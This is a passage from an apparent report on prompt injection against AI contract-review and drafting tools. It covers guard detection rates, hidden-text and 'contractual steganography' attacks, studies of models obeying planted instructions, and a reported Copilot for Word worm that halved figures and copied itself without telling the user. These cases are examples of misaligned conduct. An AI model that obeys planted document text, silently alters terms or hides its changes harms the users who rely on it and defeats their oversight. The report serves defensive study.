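In a cascade, Haiku reads every passage and Opus checks only the ones Haiku flags. In the commercial contracts, the cascade caught 90% of the in-scope attacks, with no false positives and no alarms on the harmless request. It cost 6.5 times less than using Opus for everything and only about 0.02 cents more per contract than Haiku alone, because Opus had so little to read. Using Haiku alone and ignoring alarms with confidence below 95% saved the 0.02 cents, but it caught only 84% of the in-scope attacks, and the harmless request still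 set off an alarm 65% of the time.

The LLMs also caught some of the claims that the matter is closed, which no guard could do. Opus applied a stricter definition of manipulation and caught fewer of these claims than Haiku, so a cascade that lets Opus dismiss Haiku's alarms can discard correct ones. A customer worried about such claims could send Haiku's alarms about them straight to a lawyer.

An LLM guard must read the planted text to judge it, so an attacker can write text aimed at the guard as well as at the reviewing model. The study did not test this. Liu also used fixed attack texts, and he treats his detection rates as upper bounds because an attacker who knows the guard can adapt to it. The cascade's 90% should be read as an upper bound for the same reason.

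### False alarms in 10,000 contracts

Because attacks on contracts are probably rare, even a modest false positive rate can make nearly all of a guard's alarms false. Suppose a company uses PIGuard to screen 10,000 contracts, ten of which contain one of the nine in-scope attack types. PIGuard has a false positive rate of 8.64% on commercial contracts, so it would flag about 863 of the 9,990 clean ones. Even if it caught all ten attacks, only about one alarm in 87 would be real. In the study, it flagged about half of the contracts with blunt or forged attacks and very few of those with other attacks, which suggests that it would catch about a quarter of attacks overall, or two or three of the ten.

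The cascade would catch nine of the ten. Its false alarm rate is less certain. The researchers saw no false alarms in 683 contracts, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.44% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The test may also have covered far fewer than 683 contracts. Haiku's reported false positive rates, 1.67% for the commercial contracts and 5.00% for the public ones, equal one and three contracts out of 60 and match no whole number out of 683 or 510. The researchers therefore probably ran the LLMs only on the 60 contracts per collection that they used for the attacks. With zero false positives in 60 contracts, the true rate could still be as high as about 4.9%.

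| Screening method and assumed false positive rate | False alarms | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, 8.64% | 863 | 2 or 3 | 0.3% |
| Cascade, 0% | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| Cascade, 0.44% | 44 | 9 | 17% |
| Cascade, 4.9% | 490 | 9 | 2% |

If a lawyer needs ten minutes to dismiss each false alarm, PIGuard's false alarms would take about 144 hours. The cascade's could take between 0 and 82 hours, so a company should test the cascade on several hundred of its own clean contracts before relying on it.

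The ten attacks in this example are an assumption, and a higher number would make the alarms only slightly more useful. Zhang and colleagues found attacks in 1% of résumés. If the same share of contracts contained one, about 3% of PIGuard's alarms would be real.

Heimann and colleagues recommend that a guard alert a lawyer and let the lawyer decide, instead of blocking the review. This avoids delaying a clean contract because of its length or formatting. But lawyers who see hundreds of false alarms for every real one are likely to start ignoring the alerts.

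### How often models obey

The study measured whether guards detect planted text, but not how often that text misleads the model that reviews the contract. An attack that every guard misses does no harm if it doesn't affect the model's review. The closest evidence on how often models follow planted instructions comes from other kinds of document.

Pangea's *Abusing Legal Disclaimers to Trigger Prompt Injections* (2025) examines whether legal-sounding text makes models more obedient. The security company gave twelve models a program containing code that would let an outsider control the user's computer. A comment in the program told the AI to call it safe, but all twelve flagged the code. Pangea then put the same instruction after a mock legal notice, such as a copyright warning or confidentiality notice, and several models called the code safe. Pangea calls this technique LegalPwn. TechTalks'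 *New prompt injection attack weaponizes fine print to bypass safety* names Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 3 among the models that were fooled.

A basic standing instruction from the developer to analyse code and warn about vulnerabilities helped some models and made others worse. A stronger one, which told the model to put safety first even if the user asked it not to, stopped all but one of the attacks. Pangea then wrote a more elaborate attack, and ChatGPT 4o followed it despite the stronger instruction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Microsoft's Phi 4 resisted throughout.

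These results are weak evidence that legal language itself makes models obey. The mock notices also ordered the AI not to mention them and to follow the steps below, and those commands may explain the results. Pangea did not report a test with the same commands and no legal wording. The task was code review, and the models are now old. Pangea also had a commercial interest in the results. It reported that its own guard caught every attack, and the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Pangea in September 2025 (CrowdStrike, 2025).

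*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) comes closer to contract review because it tested five models on turning business documents into structured records. One of the six tasks was to extract terms from suppliers' quotations, much as a contract tool fills in a table of key terms. Across all tasks, attacks planted in the document succeeded in 57% of trials. Success rates differed widely between models. Including trials that added the attack to the end of the prompt instead, attacks succeeded 84–90% of the time against three small open models, 56% against GPT-4o and 11% against a version of Claude Sonnet.

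Telling a model to replace a true value with a false one worked better than telling it to ignore its instructions. These falsifications succeeded every time against GPT-4o and 45% of the time against Claude. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a fact resembles a model's normal work. In a contract, this would make a planted "correction" to the liability cap more dangerous than a command to ignore instructions.

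However, the 45% may be too high. The researchers counted successes by searching the output for telltale text, so they could have counted answers that mention a planted value only to reject it. In one case, Claude kept the true total of $11,040 and warned that the quotation contained an instruction to change the price to one cent. A warning like this is more useful to a lawyer than the correct total alone, because it exposes the supplier's attempt.

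Injections already on the web succeed much less often. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections. Models complied at most 8% of the time, and the highest rate was for smaller models reading plain text. Most of these injections came from a few recurring templates, whereas a supplier can tailor its text to one contract and the questions a customer is likely to ask. Models also complied less when they received the page with its structure intact, an advantage that contract tools lose if they convert files to plain text.

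The best evidence on claims that contain no instruction comes from Amazon. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) gave five models tasks such as settling a dispute between a buyer and a seller. In one case, the order record allowed a refund of $899.99, but the buyer submitted evidence for $1,074.99. Some versions of each attack told the AI to pay the higher amount, while others falsely stated that it was the authorised amount or that the lower figure left something out. With no defence, attacks succeeded 17% of the time on average, ranging from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23% for DeepSeek V3.1.

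The researchers then added a filter that detects and removes suspected injections. It cut the success rate of direct demands from 15.0% to 2.4%. The rate fell only from 18.6% to 12.1% for false statements of fact, and from 12.4% to 9.5% for false explanations of what a record means. Like the guards that missed the claims in contracts, the filter was less effective against false claims than against direct demands.

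The Amazon researchers therefore define an injection by its author's authority instead of its wording. Planted text is an attack if it is meant to influence a decision its author has no right to make. This fits contracts well, because a supplier may propose what it will owe the customer but has no right to decide which clauses the customer's AI reads or what the AI records. A guard could apply that test to a citation limit or a claim that the matter is closed, even if neither sounds like a command.

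The test is harder to apply in contract review than in the Amazon experiment. In the experiment, the user's request specified which record to rely on, such as the order record for the refund. When a customer's AI reviews a draft contract, the draft is the main record of what the parties would owe each other. The AI has to accept the supplier's uptime clause as a statement of the offer without relying on the supplier's sentence about what lawyers have already confirmed.

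## Wording that sways the AI reviewer without instructing it

A supplier could also try to influence the customer's AI with phrases that appear in honest contracts. In the example agreement, the supplier might describe the liability cap as "a balanced allocation of risk, in accordance with generally accepted practice". This phrase doesn't instruct the AI or claim that anyone has already settled the matter. A guard strict enough to flag it would probably flag many clean contracts too.

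Robert Nogacki, a Polish lawyer, named this technique "contractual steganography" in December 2025, after the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent. In *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing* (2026), an article on the website of his law firm, Kancelaria Skarbiec, he argues that such phrases can make an AI rate a clause more favourably, while a lawyer skips them as padding.

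Some of this wording describes a term as standard or balanced, and some cites a real legal source unrelated to the clause. In Nogacki's example, a liability cap cites section 205 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, as support. Section 205 concerns good faith in performing and enforcing a contract, not caps. A drafter can also open with "it should be noted that", put the favourable description at the start of the clause, or make the clause longer so that it looks careful.

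Nogacki suggests that padding could persuade a model because developers train models partly on human ratings, which teaches them to agree with people. It could also distract a model, because models use information in the middle of a long text less well, and irrelevant filler lowers their accuracy on legal questions. He has withdrawn an earlier claim that padding mathematically reduces the attention a model gives to risky terms. He also concedes that nobody has tested visible wording of this kind on contracts in a controlled experiment, so his case rests on studies of other tasks.

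### Hidden requests in academic papers

Nogacki relies heavily on an experiment in academic peer review. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) added tiny white text to the first page of 26 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected. They asked GPT-4o to review each paper ten times with each of four prompts written by academics, so each GPT-4o average below covers 1,040 reviews. The tests on o3 and Gemini used only two papers.

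| Model | Average rating without hidden text | With "I prefer this paper to be accepted" and a request for top scores | With text telling the model it is a reviewer who wants to accept the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.93 | 9.79 | 9.01 |
| o3 | 6.40 | 9.39 | 8.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.23 | 7.78 | 8.19 |

The researchers also tested five hidden prompts that other academics had put in their own papers, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions and give only a positive review. These had no measurable effect on GPT-4o's ratings. Nogacki concludes that a preference works where a command fails because it adds to the reviewer's request instead of conflicting with it. He says this result comes from 240 trials, but those trials included a sixth prompt, a 155-word text from another study, which did raise the ratings.

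The experiment does not show that the phrasing caused the different results. Unlike the five failed commands, the successful texts began with a marker that chat systems use to open the user's turn, so GPT-4o may have processed them as part of the reviewer's own message. The "preference" also contained a command to provide the highest possible scores.

Collu and colleagues tested the marker's effect with another hidden request phrased as a preference, for GPT-4o to replace two Latin letters with their Cyrillic lookalikes. With the marker, the model complied in 90% of reviews of one paper and 95% of reviews of the other. Without it, the rates were 0% and 5%. A request for a good score might work better without the marker, because it is closer to the reviewer's task. But a supplier could not print such a marker in a visible clause without attracting attention, so this result counts against the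 idea that preference wording is enough by itself.

Blunt commands sometimes work too. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a plain hidden instruction to keep assigning 10/10 produced that score from GPT-5-mini in 30% of cases and from GPT-4o-mini in nearly 57%. Torrielli (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, hid instructions in 100 computer science papers, and ChatGPT and Gemini followed them 78% of the time. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found that most models they tested largely resisted orders to award full marks, though Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o mini sometimes obeyed. Phrasing a sentence as a command or a preference therefore does not reliably predict whether it will work.

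According to Nogacki, Collu's team later tested a defence, in February 2026, by warning GPT-5.2 not to follow any instruction it found in the PDF. The hidden text still raised the average rating from 7.30 to 9.82, as much as it did without the warning. Nogacki attributes this to the text expressing a preference rather than an instruction. But if the text again carried the marker, the model may have taken it for the reviewer's own request, which the warning did not cover. Either way, such a warning in a contract tool's standing instructions is weak protection.

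### Irrelevant wording in legal questions

Studies of legal tasks come closer to contract review. In *AFL-Law*, Malhotra and Dawar (2026) asked models to decide 100 cases from the Indian Supreme Court, then added legally irrelevant material and counted how many verdicts changed. They tested Llama 4, Grok 4-3, Grok 4-20-R, and GPT-5.4 at two levels of reasoning effort. An expert cue favouring one side changed 37% of Grok 4-3's verdicts and 33% of Llama 4's. Framing the case in one side's favour changed 71% of GPT-5.4's verdicts at the lower effort level and all of Grok 4-20-R's.

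These rates are high, but slanting how a whole case is presented is a much bigger change than adding "generally accepted practice" to one clause. Models also give different answers to identical prompts, so some of the changed answers may be ordinary variation. Nogacki suggests that GPT-5.4's rate rose from 71% to 76% with longer reasoning because a more attentive model is influenced more by the planted wording, but a difference of five cases in 100 could easily be chance.

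*FRAGILE*, a larger set of tests that includes legal judgments, also found that framing the same facts differently can change models' decisions. The effect varies by model, though. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* reworded legal scenarios in everyday language and gave them to three leading models, whose results ranged from almost no change to a steady decline. A customer therefore cannot assume that its tool is as easily swayed as the worst model in *AFL-Law*.

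In *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement*, Devadiga and Lakshman (2026) tested how AI models respond when a user disputes a correct answer without giving any legal reason. They used 180 questions, mostly on US law and some about contract clauses. Across 6,305 exchanges, models abandoned an initially correct answer 62.1% of the time. On questions with four choices, they adopted the wrong answer the researchers had planted 49.6% of the time. Nogacki cites the 49.6% figure as if it covered every question.

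This is weak evidence about contracts because the pressure came from the user. A supplier cannot use the contract to argue with the AI after it answers, and the user of the customer's tool is the customer's lawyer. Deference to the user could even protect the customer. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models in simulated legal consultations, found that they tend to base their analysis on the client's account. A customer's AI that did this would favor the customer's account over the supplier's wording. Nogacki acknowledges that deference to a document's author is his inference.

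*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) supports that inference better, because the misleading material was in sources given to the model, not in the user's messages. As the amount of this material increased, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 14.8% on legal questions and from 65.2% to 50.5% on medical questions. Larger models were more easily misled. The Amazon experiments on disputed refunds also showed that models sometimes accept an interested party's false statements. In both studies, however, the text misstated something that mattered to the answer, whereas calling a cap "balanced" is an opinion and may be fair.

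### Citations, consensus and plain assertions

Nogacki summarises an early test of decorative citations, which Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues ran in 2024. They added a fake reference to the weaker of two answers and recorded how often a judge switched to that answer. Claude 3 Opus switched in 70% of cases, GPT-4 in 66% and GPT-4o in 32%. Human judges switched in 37%, the same rate as random choice. These models are now old, and choosing between two answers is a different task from checking a clause against a playbook.

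Nogacki also cites an August 2026 study by Apurv Verma that tested fourteen model configurations on legal citations. The configurations caught 93–100% of citations to nonexistent cases. When the case was right but the page number was wrong, they caught only 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. Nogacki infers that a model checks whether a source exists but not whether it supports the claim. A wrong page number is a subtler error than an irrelevant source, so these figures do not measure how often a model would accept section 205 as support for a liability cap.

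Two other studies suggest that what a sentence asserts matters more than the authority or popular opinion it cites. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that assess records of other AI agents' work. A note stating that something was present in the record swayed the judges far more than a note asking them to check. The effect was stronger when the statement was definite or came from an expert, but a note that named a source and asserted nothing had about the same effect as neutral text of the same length. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that process both images and text, found that a bare wrong statement from the user led them to a wrong answer 57.91% of the time, compared with 45.11% for appeals to authority and 39.78% for appeals to what most people think.

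The two studies differ on how much an expert source adds, but in both a plain assertion was enough to sway the model. This suggests that "this cap is reasonable" may work as well in a contract as "this cap reflects generally accepted practice". A lawyer who looks only for elaborate phrases could miss the plainer wording.

*Grounded but Not Immune* also gives two reasons to expect weaker effects in contracts. Notes inserted in the middle of the record had about half the effect of notes in the judge's instructions or in a final message from the user, and a supplier's clause, like the record, is part of the material under review. Notes urging leniency, which is what the supplier wants, also generally had less effect than notes urging severity.

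### Why borderline clauses are most exposed

Favourable wording matters most for borderline clauses. Suppose the customer's AI scores each clause out of 100, the lawyer sees only those that score below 50, and favourable wording adds five points. A clause that would have scored 47 now scores 52, so the lawyer never sees it, while one that would have scored 30 still goes to the lawyer.

| Liability cap | Score without padding | Score with padding | Does the lawyer see it? |
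|---|---|---|---|
| Two months' fees ($200,000) | 10 | 15 | Yes, either way |
| Nine months' fees ($900,000) | 47 | 52 | Only without padding |
| Twelve months' fees ($1.2 million) | 75 | 80 | No, either way |

These scores are invented, but they show how a small effect could cost the customer up to $300,000 in lost compensation without making an outrageous term look acceptable. Suppliers often ask for as much as they think the customer will accept, so negotiated terms tend to be close to that limit.

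Nogacki reports that Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern. A fake reference changed GPT-4's preference in 40% of comparisons when the two answers were of similar quality, but in only 4–9% when one was clearly better. The 66% he gives for GPT-4 elsewhere must be a different measure, since an overall rate cannot be higher than the rate in every group. The contrast between close and clear cases is more useful than the exact percentages.

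A precise playbook rule leaves less room for this kind of influence. If the rule requires a cap of at least twelve months' fees, a nine-month cap fails however the supplier describes it. If the rule requires only a "reasonable" cap, the AI has to judge whether the cap is reasonable, and the supplier's description may be the only text in the contract that addresses this.

### Asking narrower questions

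Nogacki advises lawyers to ask about a specific clause instead of the whole contract, and to request answers they can check against the text. "List every event in which the customer cannot recover its losses" is safer than "assess the risks of this agreement". *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) provides some experimental support. Models tended to keep their answers under pressure when they could check the disputed claim, and were more likely to follow the user when checking took more effort. The paper also recommends asking questions without suggesting an answer. The experiment tested the general principle in scripted four-turn conversations, not on a counterparty's draft.

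Narrow questions can miss terms elsewhere in the contract. A question about clause 4 would not reveal clause 17's exclusion for hosting failures, so the lawyer should keep the question specific but have the AI search the whole agreement. Even then, the AI may misread the text. For *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues created more than 7,500 contracts with deliberate flaws, and Nogacki reports that models often missed the subtle flaws. Narrow questions also offer little protection against planted falsehoods, since most of the attacks that Heimann and colleagues wrote targeted a single true-or-false question.

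Telling the AI which side it is on may also help. According to Nogacki, the hidden requests in Collu's experiment failed when the reviewer asked for a negative review. A customer's lawyer could similarly ask the AI for the strongest objections to each clause, though it would probably raise some weak ones too.

### Comparing the contract with and without padding

Nogacki also proposes having the AI assess a contract with and without its padding. If the AI rates the full version more favourably, a lawyer would examine the wording that made the difference. Nogacki suggests that the parties agree on a plain "operative" text containing only definitions, rights, obligations, caps and deadlines. Both sides' AI tools would review this text, but the parties would still sign the full version.

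Studies such as *AFL-Law* already use this kind of comparison to measure how easily models are swayed. This supports using it to test a tool, but Nogacki reports no trial of it as a defence in real contract review. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* proposes a similar test for legal AI. The tester gives the system the same task twice, changing only what the user seems to want, and then changes a fact that should matter. *Designed to Agree* recommends repeating the test many times.

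To test the nine-month cap, a customer could ask the AI the same question 20 times with the padding and 20 times without it. If the AI accepted the cap 18 times with the padding and eight times without it, the difference would be too large to put down to chance. Replacing the padding with neutral text of the same length would help show whether the wording or the added length changed the answers. The customer should also try a two-month cap, because a tool that accepts that too has a more basic problem than sensitivity to padding.

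It can be hard to decide what counts as padding. A statement that the parties are "sophisticated" and negotiated "at arm's length" can affect whether a court enforces a clause, so removing it may properly change the AI's assessment. Nogacki therefore wants a lawyer to prepare the shorter text, and treats a difference between the AI's assessments of the two versions as a warning, not proof of manipulation. But that lawyer has to read the phrases that lawyers supposedly skip, and could judge them directly. The method makes more sense for testing a tool on a sample of contracts, or for checking a few valuable clauses, than for routine review.

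### Using several models

If models have different weaknesses, a clause that sways one may not sway another, and a lawyer can look more closely where their answers differ. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* found that the most effective kind of pressure varied by model. The model that best resisted claims of legal authority still changed its answer on 70.7% of questions when the user simply disagreed. These results show that models have different weaknesses, but the study did not establish that comparing models catches manipulated clauses.

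The benefit depends on how often the models fail together. If padding sways each of two models 30% of the time and their errors are independent, it will sway both 9% of the time. If they always fail on the same clauses, it will sway both 30% of the time, and their agreement will give the lawyer false confidence. Some weaknesses appear to be shared. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, a bare assertion was the most effective form of single-message pressure on almost every model. Models will also disagree about borderline clauses for ordinary reasons, so a customer should first measure how often they disagree on trusted contracts.

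## When the AI edits the contract: altered drafts and how to detect them

Planted text can do more lasting damage when the AI can edit documents, because an altered clause stays in the file and can end up in the signed agreement, while a false answer affects only the people who read it. Lawyers also expect a draft to change between versions, so one more change may not stand out.

### How planted text becomes a changed term

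Lawyers seldom draft a contract from scratch. A lawyer might give an AI editing assistant the supplier's proposal and last year's agreement and ask for a new version. The assistant adds both documents to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from, and inserts the model's wording into the draft.

If one of the sources contains planted text, the model may treat that text as part of the request and make the attacker's changes along with the lawyer's. The attacker never opens the draft, which comes from the lawyer's own account, so colleagues and the counterparty have little reason to doubt that the lawyer intended every word. Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) notes that such an attack can be hard to trace because legitimate users create and edit the affected documents.

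### The Copilot for Word demonstration

The Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy demonstrated these steps in Copilot for Word, Microsoft's AI assistant for drafting and editing documents. He disclosed the attack in *Context Collapse, Part 3* on 28 July 2026.

The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* describes an attack that began with a Word document containing instructions in white, eight-point type. Copilot passed the document to the model as plain text, so the model received the hidden words too. According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, one instruction was to halve every financial figure in the quarterly report Copilot was drafting. The other was to copy the hidden prompt into the new report and conceal it there, under the pretext of source tracking and formatting for readability. Copilot followed both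 instructions without informing the user.

If an assistant halves every amount in a report, the totals still add up and the percentages stay the same, so a colleague who checked the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. Only a comparison with the company's accounts would reveal the change.

The new report contained the hidden prompt, so when someone used it as a source for another Copilot draft, Copilot altered that draft too and copied the prompt into it. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that the prompt kept spreading this way even after the original malicious file was gone.

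According to The Next Web, the infection spreads only when Copilot drafts or edits a document with an infected file in the model's context. But the user doesn't have to choose that file. In a mode called Work IQ, Copilot searches the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, for relevant material and may pick up an infected document there.

Måløy cites an earlier experiment, Morris II, in which self-copying prompts spread between AI email assistants. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *AI Worming through Word* (2026) that he had seen plenty of white text before, but Måløy's was the first example he had seen that deliberately replicated itself.

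### 144 days of fixes

Måløy gave Microsoft his exact prompts, videos and steps for repeating the attack. He originally allowed 90 days before disclosure, and the period grew to 144.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour and starts work on a fix |
| 3 April | Microsoft releases a new editing feature, "Edit with Copilot" |
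| 9 April | Måløy finds that his original wording no longer works, then succeeds with a new prompt that manipulates financial figures |
| 8 June | Microsoft asks him to delay disclosure until 15 July |
| 14 July | Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy repeats the attack, including the self-copying, on the newer GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | After a further two-week delay, Måløy discloses the attack, which still works |

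Måløy got past the April fix within six days and the July fix within one. The tests of guards used fixed attack texts, whereas Måløy rewrote the prompt after each failure. A supplier could do the same in private by buying a Copilot subscription and testing its document before sending it.

Microsoft gave a more favourable account in a statement quoted by TechRadar: "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher." The company added that it uses several layers of safeguards and keeps strengthening them. The two accounts are compatible if Microsoft meant only the specific prompts Måløy had reported. CyberInsider (2026) states that the fixes blocked his original prompts but modified ones still worked.

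As of 18 August, Microsoft had blocked specific methods, but suitable changes to the prompt could still restore the whole attack chain, according to *Copilot w Wordzie miał pomagać w tworzeniu dokumentów. Mógł rozsiewać wirusy* (Lis, 2026). Microsoft does not appear to have publicly announced a complete fix since then, so customers should assume that some version of the attack still works.

Måløy did not publish his prompts, so outsiders cannot measure how often they succeed. Microsoft's confirmation in March is good evidence that the attack was real, but the demonstration does not show whether one in two infected documents would alter a draft or one in fifty.

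Måløy advises customers to treat outside documents as untrusted, to review each attachment before giving it to Copilot, and to review the result before sharing it. His white text would not have been visible on screen, so the review of an attachment has to include its extracted text. Reviewing the result is difficult without something to compare the draft with. The Next Web says that checking everything the assistant touches is close to doing the work yourself.

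### The same steps in the example agreement

Måløy used a financial report, and nobody has publicly demonstrated the full attack chain on a contract. The steps would be the same, but the attacker would need a more selective instruction, because halving every dollar figure in the example agreement would cut the supplier's own annual fee from $1.2 million to $600,000.

Suppose the supplier sends a description of its service as a separate Word file. The customer's lawyer attaches it and asks the assistant to update the agreement to match. The file contains hidden instructions to raise the annual fee by 10% and reduce the liability cap from twelve months' fees to two. If the assistant follows them, the customer's new draft sets the annual fee at $1.32 million, $120,000 more than before, and limits the supplier's liability to $220,000.

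The customer then sends this draft to the supplier as its own proposal, and the supplier only has to accept it. Someone in the customer's finance department would probably notice the fee, because the company has budgeted $1.2 million. Fewer people remember a liability cap, so a careful attacker would change only the cap.

A supplier might also leave out the instruction to copy the prompt. With that instruction, if the customer's lawyers later used the infected agreement as a source for a contract with another company, that contract could get a two-month cap too. The first supplier would gain nothing from this, and each copy of the prompt would be further evidence against it. Self-copying makes more sense for an outsider who wants to disrupt a whole company or reach documents it cannot send anyone directly.

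### Errors without an attacker

Editing assistants also alter documents even without an attack. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, Microsoft, 2026) measures this with DELEGATE-52, a test covering 52 professional domains.

Edits are hard to score automatically because someone usually has to write the correct answer first. The researchers avoided this by pairing each instruction with its reverse. In one task, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one list in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts, so any difference is an error. The researchers ran ten of these "round trips" in a row to simulate 20 edits.

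The final document received a score from 0 to 100 for how well it matched the original. Each domain had its own program that compared content instead of spelling. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, while writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams does not.

The researchers tested 19 models. The table shows the best three.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one severe error in 20 edits |
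|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |

These three lost an average of 25% of the content by the end, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. Severe errors, defined as drops of at least ten points in a single round trip, caused about 80% of the total loss. Many round trips were nearly perfect, so a lawyer who checks a few edits and finds them clean has learned little about the next one.

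Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly kept it but introduced errors. Such errors are more dangerous in a contract than deletions because a liability clause with the wrong cap looks complete, while a missing clause leaves a gap in the numbering.

The 25% figure is a poor estimate of how much of a contract an assistant would damage. The domains the researchers discuss include accounting, recipes and fiction. They chose domains with a standard plain-text format, such as subtitle files, while contracts usually exist as Word files or PDFs. Many of their tasks also restructure a whole document, which models handled less well than local changes, while most requests to edit a contract concern a clause or two.

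GPT 5.4's scores fell as documents got longer. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens, 72.3 at 6,000 (about the length of a typical contract) and 59.9 at 10,000. Removing irrelevant documents from the context raised its final score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. A lawyer can get some of this benefit by attaching only the sources that an edit requires, which also leaves fewer documents that could contain planted text.

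Newer models probably make fewer of these errors. In the same test, OpenAI's GPT 4o scored 14.7 and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. But better accuracy does not necessarily protect against attackers. Måløy's attack worked on GPT-5.6, which is newer than any OpenAI model in the test.

Accidental errors also give an attacker an excuse. A supplier who benefits from a two-month cap can say that the customer's software made a mistake, and the customer would struggle to prove otherwise unless it has the planted text. The customer can use the same comparison to detect a changed cap whether the change was accidental or deliberate.

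### Whether an AI reviewer notices an altered term

A customer might hope a second AI would notice the change. Roy Choudhury and colleagues at Arizona State University tested a similar ability with more than 7,500 altered contracts. They made these by using a Gemini model to plant flaws in contracts from the public collections CUAD and ContractNLI. Some flaws made parts of a contract conflict with each other, and others made it conflict with the law. Both groups included vague wording, missing terms, misused defined terms, broken structure and direct contradictions.

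In the simplest test, the researchers supplied original and altered contracts and asked whether there were any discrepancies. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged between 90% and 96% of the altered CUAD contracts, depending on the type of flaw, but only about half of the contracts it flagged had been altered. Together with its overall accuracy of just under 50%, this implies that it also flagged about 95% of the originals.

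The other models did little better. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right about half the time on CUAD, and GPT-4o-mini about a third of the time. GPT-4o-mini's score is so far below chance that it suggests a problem with the question as well as the model. The originals are real contracts and may contain flaws, so some alarms counted as errors may have been correct.

The researchers also asked the models to find and explain each flaw. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the four models tested, graded the explanations out of five. They typically gave about 4 for clarity but only 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. A lawyer could easily mistake such an explanation for a thorough review because it reads well.

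All four models in the study are old, and current ones should do better, but a better model would not solve the main problem for the example agreement. The planted flaws in the study conflict with the law or another part of the contract, while a cap of two months' fees conflicts with neither. It is a normal term that some customers accept, so a reviewer who sees only the altered draft cannot know that the parties agreed on twelve months. A playbook with a minimum cap or a comparison with the previous version would expose the change.

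### Comparing the draft with the last agreed version

CyberInsider advises users to verify important changes in legal and financial documents instead of relying on Copilot's output. The most direct way is to run ordinary comparison software, which marks every difference between two texts as a redline. This software does not interpret the words, so planted text cannot make it omit a change.

The assistant's summary of its edits is much weaker evidence. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot mentioned neither the halved figures nor the copied prompt. Asking another model how similar two versions are is also unreliable. Laban and colleagues found that general measures of similarity, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, explained at most 25% of the variation in the team's detailed scores.

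Suppose the customer and supplier last agreed on version 4 of the example agreement. The customer's lawyer asks the assistant to extend the payment deadline from 30 to 45 days and attaches the supplier's service description, which contains the hidden text. The assistant produces version 5, and the comparison software finds three differences.

| Place | Version 4 | Version 5 | Did the lawyer ask for this? |
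|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 6, payment | "within 30 days" | "within 45 days" | Yes |
| Clause 9, liability | "twelve months' fees" | "two months' fees" | No |
| After the signatures | Nothing | A paragraph of instructions to AI systems | No |

The lawyer reads three changes instead of 60 pages and finds one that would lower the cap by $1 million. The software also finds the hidden paragraph because it compares words regardless of colour. But a redline that keeps the original formatting might show the paragraph in white, so the lawyer should also check the plain list of changes.

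The lawyer should compare the two files directly instead of relying on Word's "track changes" feature. The tracked changes are an incomplete record if someone turned the feature off for a while or accepted some of the changes.

Comparing the edited draft with the original works well only if the list of differences is short. If the assistant rewrites the whole agreement in smoother language, the redline may contain hundreds of changes, and a tired reviewer could miss "twelve" becoming "two". Asking the assistant to "improve the drafting" of an entire contract therefore makes the best control much weaker.

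### Limiting edits to named clauses

A contract tool can keep the list short by restricting what the assistant may change. To change the payment deadline, the tool would request new wording from the model for clause 6 only. Ordinary software would then insert that wording into version 4 and copy every other clause unchanged. The hidden text could still influence clause 6, but it could not change clause 9.

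The software has to enforce this limit, because a lawyer's instruction to change nothing else is only more text in the same context as the attacker's instructions. Giving a model tools for precise edits is not enough either. Laban and colleagues let four models read files, write files and run code, and the models' final scores were on average six points lower than without the tools. GPT 5.4 used code for 45% of its edits and wrote out files directly for 49%. A better setup than the basic one used in the study might have helped, but the models were still free to rewrite anything.

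Some requests affect the whole agreement, such as replacing a party's old company name. A find-and-replace command can do this without a model. For changes that need judgement in many places, the lawyer can approve a list of clauses in advance and let the assistant edit them one at a time.

Even if the assistant can edit only the clause the lawyer names, it can use that clause to change the effect of others. When asked to change the deadline in clause 6 to 45 days, the assistant could also add a sentence there that begins "Notwithstanding clause 9" and limits the supplier's liability to two months' fees. The wording of clause 9 would stay as the parties agreed, but the new sentence would override it. The redline would show the sentence, so the lawyer has to read all the new wording in clause 6, not just check the deadline. If the lawyer asks the assistant to edit the liability clause itself,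 restricting edits to the named clause doesn't protect it.

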